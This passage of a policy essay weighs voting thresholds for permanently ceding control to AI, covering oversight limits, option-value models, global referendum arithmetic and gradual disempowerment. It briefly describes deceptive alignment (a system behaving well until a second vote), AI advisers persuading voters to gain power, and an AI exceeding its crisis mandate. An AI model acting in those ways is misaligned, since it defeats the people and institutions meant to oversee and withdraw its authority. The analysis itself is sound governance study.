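Rost examines a hypothetical AI authority that has most of these safeguards. Its powers cover only a specified domain, people can override or dissolve it, and it needs regular reauthorisation. He also assumes it is at least trying to do its job. Unlike existing institutions, it is far more capable than any person or organisation that oversees it.

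He compares this authority with a central bank, which publishes its minutes, answers legislators' questions and can lose its leaders when their terms end. Even if the minutes are obscure, the questions and appointments provide some control. All these checks work because legislators and their economists can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. An AI system far more capable than its overseers could publish reasoning they cannot follow and give explanations they cannot evaluate, so they would not know when to impose a penalty.

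Suppose each of three checks has a 10% chance of missing a serious abuse. All three will miss it in one case in a thousand if the checks are independent, but in one case in ten if they all depend on the same human ability and fail together.

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. Democratic theory holds that people should be able to understand and contest authority, so a system they cannot understand is bound to fail its tests. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but the AI system's failure still follows largely from how he defines the system. How far the result applies to a real system depends on how closely that system fits his definition.

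People do not always need to follow an expert's reasoning. Airline passengers can judge safety from the accident record without understanding aerodynamics. Rost accepts that a good record can support authority, and suggests restricting an AI system to areas where people can assess outcomes. Assessing outcomes becomes harder if the system influences the statistics people use to judge it, or if nobody can work out what would have happened without it.

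Other AI systems could also help with oversight. Rost thinks several systems that check one another would reduce the danger of a single failure. However, they might share the same flaws, and people would then depend on AI to tell them when to overrule AI.

As the gap in ability between AI and people grows, a revocable grant of control can become irrevocable without any change in the law. Whoever sets the threshold should ask whether people could withdraw the grant both on the day of the vote and ten or twenty years later.

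### Six rules for a permanent grant

| Rule | Main argument for it | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | It treats both sides alike | Grants that most voters oppose |
| Two-thirds of voters | Support should survive ordinary swings | Grants that divide voters closely |
| Two votes, years apart | People can learn and reconsider | Grants that win only during a brief surge of support |
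| A majority of people and of states | Large countries should not decide for small ones | Grants whose support comes from a few large countries |
| Unanimity of states | No state should lose its powers without agreeing | Grants that any state rejects |
| No majority is enough | Voters may not end later voters' power to choose | Every permanent grant |

The case for a simple majority is much weaker for permanently ceding control to AI than for ordinary decisions, because the losers get no later vote on the subject. Even if 90% of people later wanted control back, they could not have it. The fairness of majority rule is therefore a good reason to let a simple majority grant AI control that can be revoked, but not to let it end majority rule.

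Under a two-thirds rule, support could fall by almost 17 percentage points before the majority disappeared. An existing AI proposal uses this threshold for a much smaller decision. *Article IV* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It would let two-thirds of an Executive Council authorise exceptions to limits on AI training, for purposes such as medical technology. If two-thirds is the right standard for such exceptions, it seems too low for giving up control permanently.

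Requiring two votes would protect against a decision passing only because support was temporarily high on the day of the vote. Suppose settled support is 48%, and each result varies around that level with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single majority vote would pass 31% of the time, but two independent votes would both pass only about 10% of the time. If settled support were 60%, both would pass about 99% of the time.

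Between the votes, people could try the system under a revocable grant. The trial would reveal ordinary incompetence, but it might not reveal what AI researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during testing but pursues different ones afterwards. Such a system could govern well until the second vote, making its good record misleading.

A rule that counts states as well as people would stop the most populous countries from imposing a grant of control on everyone else. Requiring unanimity among states would go further by giving each one a veto, but Buchanan and Tullock's analysis suggests that the last state to agree could then demand enormous concessions. Counting states also raises the question of who speaks for each one, since a dictator's signature would count as consent even if almost everyone in the country opposed the grant.

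If **no majority is enough**, voters can delegate as much control as they like but must always be able to take it back. This rule resembles an unamendable clause that protects elections. The strongest objection is that a permanent grant might also protect people, because a future dictator could not capture a system that nobody can control. But permanence would leave no remedy if the system went wrong, and Rost warns that even a bounded AI authority would create a catastrophic single point of failure. A more practical objection is that an absolute ban offers no lawful route in an emergency, so leaders who believed they had to act might ignore it.

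### How the weight of the future changes the answer

Moldovanu and Rosar's option-value model can show how the best threshold depends on the future. Here, leaving stands for a permanent grant of control to AI, and the winners are the people who would be better off under it in a given period. The table gives solutions to their equation for three patterns of support from the family they use in their examples.

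| Weight of the next period (δ) | One-third gain on average | Half gain on average | Two-thirds gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.9 | Never | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.99 | Never | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 0.999 | Never | 96.9% | 55.8% |

With one vote a year, a δ of 0.999 means discounting the future by about 0.1% a year, so a benefit 500 years away still counts for about 60% of the same benefit today. If half of all people gain on average, the best threshold approaches unanimity as δ approaches 1. If only a third gain, the threshold reaches unanimity at a δ of 0.75, and above that no majority justifies the grant.

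If two-thirds gain on average, however, the threshold never rises above about 56%, no matter how much the future counts. Waiting then postpones a lasting benefit, which becomes larger the more the future counts. Concern for the distant future is therefore not enough to justify a very high threshold, because the conclusion also depends on whether people would gain from giving up control for good.

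That gain is easy to overestimate if a permanent grant is compared only with government without AI. People could instead give the same system a revocable grant and, if it governed well, receive most of the benefits for as long as they renewed it. A permanent grant is better only if permanence itself helps, perhaps by preventing capture or by letting other countries rely on the system's promises. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of people would usually gain from permanence in these ways, so the other two columns are probably better guides.

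The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI system's quality is lasting but not yet known. A revocable grant of control could let people discover that quality before they decide whether to cede control permanently, unless the system's faults appeared only afterward.

### When waiting is dangerous

Delaying superintelligence could lead to more deaths. According to UN projections reproduced in INED's *All countries*, the world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026 and 7.7 deaths a year per thousand people, or about 64 million deaths a year. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that frees people from biological ageing. People who care greatly about their own or their family's survival would then have a strong reason to want it quickly. The paper also notes that the arrival of superintelligence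 might be dangerous, so people who place little value on distant years of life might prefer to postpone it until they were close to death.

The medical benefits of AI are a reason to develop it and use it in medicine. They support ceding control only if they depend on AI having permanent authority, and an AI system could presumably design drugs without that authority.

The danger that a rival will act first is harder to answer. Take the middle column above with δ at 0.99, where the best threshold is 90.9%. Now add a probability *q* that, after each no, a rival hands control to its own AI system before the next vote and imposes it on everyone. If the average person is worse off under the rival's system by a total of *L*, after discounting, the equation becomes

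Δ = δ[(1 − *q*) E[max(0, Δ + ½ − *p*)] − *qL*].

As before, Δ is the option value, *p* is the share of winners, and the best threshold is ½ + Δ. In the right-hand column below, the rival's system leaves the average person worse off in every period by a tenth of the difference between winning and losing, so *L* is 10.

| Chance per period that a rival acts first | Rival's system is no worse | Rival's system is worse |
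|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.5% | 89.1% | 67.5% |
| 1% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| 2% | 85.3% | 36.8% |

The risk of losing the choice has little effect on the threshold by itself, but a small chance of permanent rule by a worse system lowers it greatly. If that chance is 2% per period, acting first would be best even if only 37% of people gained from it at the time. Concern for the future, which earlier pushed the threshold towards unanimity, lowers it once this risk is included.

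These figures depend on the assumptions that granting control first would stop the rival and that only a permanent grant would do so. The second assumption is doubtful, because a country's advantage comes from what its AI system can do and how freely that system can act. Voters could instead approve broad emergency powers that expire after a year.

Competition gives countries and developers reasons to weaken the safeguards that make such powers revocable. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that insist on human decisions in defence or economic planning to fall behind those that give AI more power. Bostrom and his co-authors add that developers in a race may be less willing to accept delays for testing and installing controls. If human review were too slow for a system to be useful in a crisis, a revocable grant of power would be much less appealing.

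A high threshold in one country does not restrain the others. An agreement between rivals would remove more of the danger than a lower threshold would. Nobody should simply trust people who want the power about the size of the danger, because they have an obvious reason to claim that a rival is about to act.

### Who would vote?

If an AI system would have authority over everyone, a national referendum would decide the matter for billions of people who had no vote in it. A world referendum would raise the question of whether to count people, countries or both.

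The UN has 193 member states, so 97 make a majority. According to the 2026 figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*, the 97 smallest have about 285 million people in total, or 3.4% of the world's population. The seven largest (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have 51%. If each group voted together, the seven largest could therefore outvote the other 186 in a count of people alone, and the 97 smallest could outvote the rest in a count of states alone.

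A double majority prevents both results but gives small countries great power to block a grant. If just over half the voters in each of the 97 smallest countries opposed a grant, it would fail even if everyone else in the world supported it. The table gives approximate figures, treating people of every age as voters.

| Rule | Most people that the winning side could outvote | Fewest people who could block the grant |
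|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion |
| Two-thirds | 2.77 billion | 2.77 billion |
| 90% | 830 million | 830 million |
| A majority of people and of states | 4.15 billion | 143 million |
| A majority of people in every state | 4.15 billion | 4,700 |

Even with a 90% threshold, the winners could outvote 830 million people, more than the population of Europe. At 99%, they could outvote 83 million, about the population of Germany. Requiring a majority in every state would let about 4,700 people in Tuvalu stop the grant. But the grant could still pass with almost half of the world opposed if opponents were a minority in each country, so a veto for every state is no substitute for a high threshold among voters.

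Forethought rejects both one person, one vote and one country, one vote for its proposed AGI project. It argues that AI could allow rapid population growth through digital citizens or artificial wombs, so a country could seize power by multiplying its voters. Giving each country an equal vote would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. (By Worldometer's figures, only 63 UN members are that small, so Forethought's count seems to include dependent territories.) Forethought prefers fixed votes weighted by country, though it admits that the weights could become very disproportionate over time.

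Forethought also favours a coalition of democracies over a global democracy, partly because global voters might support authoritarian rule. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people said that government by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. People who would accept an unaccountable human leader might also accept an unaccountable AI system, so a worldwide majority for permanently granting control to AI is plausible. But excluding countries because of how their people might vote would make it much harder to claim that humanity had consented.

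Most of the people bound by a permanent grant of control to AI could not vote on it, because they have not been born yet. At the current rate of about 133 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 63 years than are alive today. They would include the children and grandchildren of people who voted against the grant.

### Unclear questions and persuaded voters

A very large majority is weak evidence of consent if people disagree about what they approved. "Should AI have authority over public decisions?" could refer to traffic lights or to nuclear weapons. A clear question would have to specify the system, its powers, whether those powers would pass to later versions, and that nobody could withdraw them. If the system could rewrite itself, voters would be giving permanent power to something that did not yet exist and that no ballot wording could describe.

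Many voters might also rely on AI for advice on how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how well AI systems can influence people's emotions and write persuasively. This ability matters more if the systems advising voters would gain power from the result.

A higher threshold gives some protection against persuasion. Suppose 40% of people would support a grant without any persuasion. The system's supporters would have to convert one in six opponents to reach 50%, but five in six to reach 90%. This protection depends on different people resisting for different reasons. It is much weaker if billions of people use the same few assistants and the same argument works on most of them. In that case, 90% support might mostly reflect how persuasive the systems were, rather than what people would have decided by themselves.

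Holding two votes would not solve this problem, because the systems would have more time to persuade people. Voters would need information from sources that had nothing to gain. Human experts could provide some of it, but only on subjects where they could still judge the system's claims, and Rost expects that ability to fail.

### Control lost without a ballot

People might also lose control without voting to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, and governments automate their offices to save money. Politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Elections continue but have less and less influence on what happens.

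Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting is only part of what keeps governments responsive. States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Rulers who depend on oil revenue can already listen less to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. If AI also ran its security forces, the state would no longer face the risk of soldiers refusing orders.

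Rost describes a version in which voters' representatives approve every step. An AI system does well in one area, so the legislature gives it another. During a crisis it exceeds its mandate and succeeds, so the legislature approves the action afterwards. If each delegation reduces the amount of control people can take back by 3%, that amount falls below half its original level after 23 delegations, even though each one might deserve its simple majority.

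Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts underestimate public resistance. Kulveit and colleagues focus on pressures that reinforce one another, while Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and sometimes reverse it. He argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. His historical comparisons make steady, unopposed decline less plausible, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. People seem more likely to resist changes they notice, such as losing their jobs, than a gradual change in who drafts regulations.

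A law could address this with a standing threshold for the combined effect of many steps. It could require an annual measure of human control and set a level at which stricter rules begin. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, their role in courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still influence outcomes. With a limit of 80% in the example above, the eighth delegation would trigger the stricter rules.

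The stricter rules would have to cover existing delegations as well as new ones. If existing delegations continued by default, a minority could keep them in force, like the loggers who already hold permits. Past the limit, each delegation should expire unless a supermajority renews it, and a simple majority should be able to end one at any time. The rule would also need entrenchment, or a simple majority could repeal it and keep delegating. This entrenchment would be easier to defend than most, because the rule would preserve later voters' power to decide.

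Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit would be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question when human influence becomes critically weak. Officials might also need AI to collect and interpret the figures. Many important steps happen inside companies, so the law would have to cover both public and private decisions. Firms would have a strong financial reason to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, particularly if other countries do not adopt them.

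The European Union's experience suggests that a warning threshold needs consequences. If national parliaments with a third of the allotted votes object that a draft EU law should be left to member states, the Commission must review the draft but can keep it unchanged. Twelve parliaments first triggered this procedure in 2012. The Commission did not accept their objections but withdrew the draft, saying that member governments did not support it. A standing threshold for AI would be stronger if crossing it automatically put the expiry dates into effect. A country would have to adopt it early, while people could still run essential services if a delegation expired.
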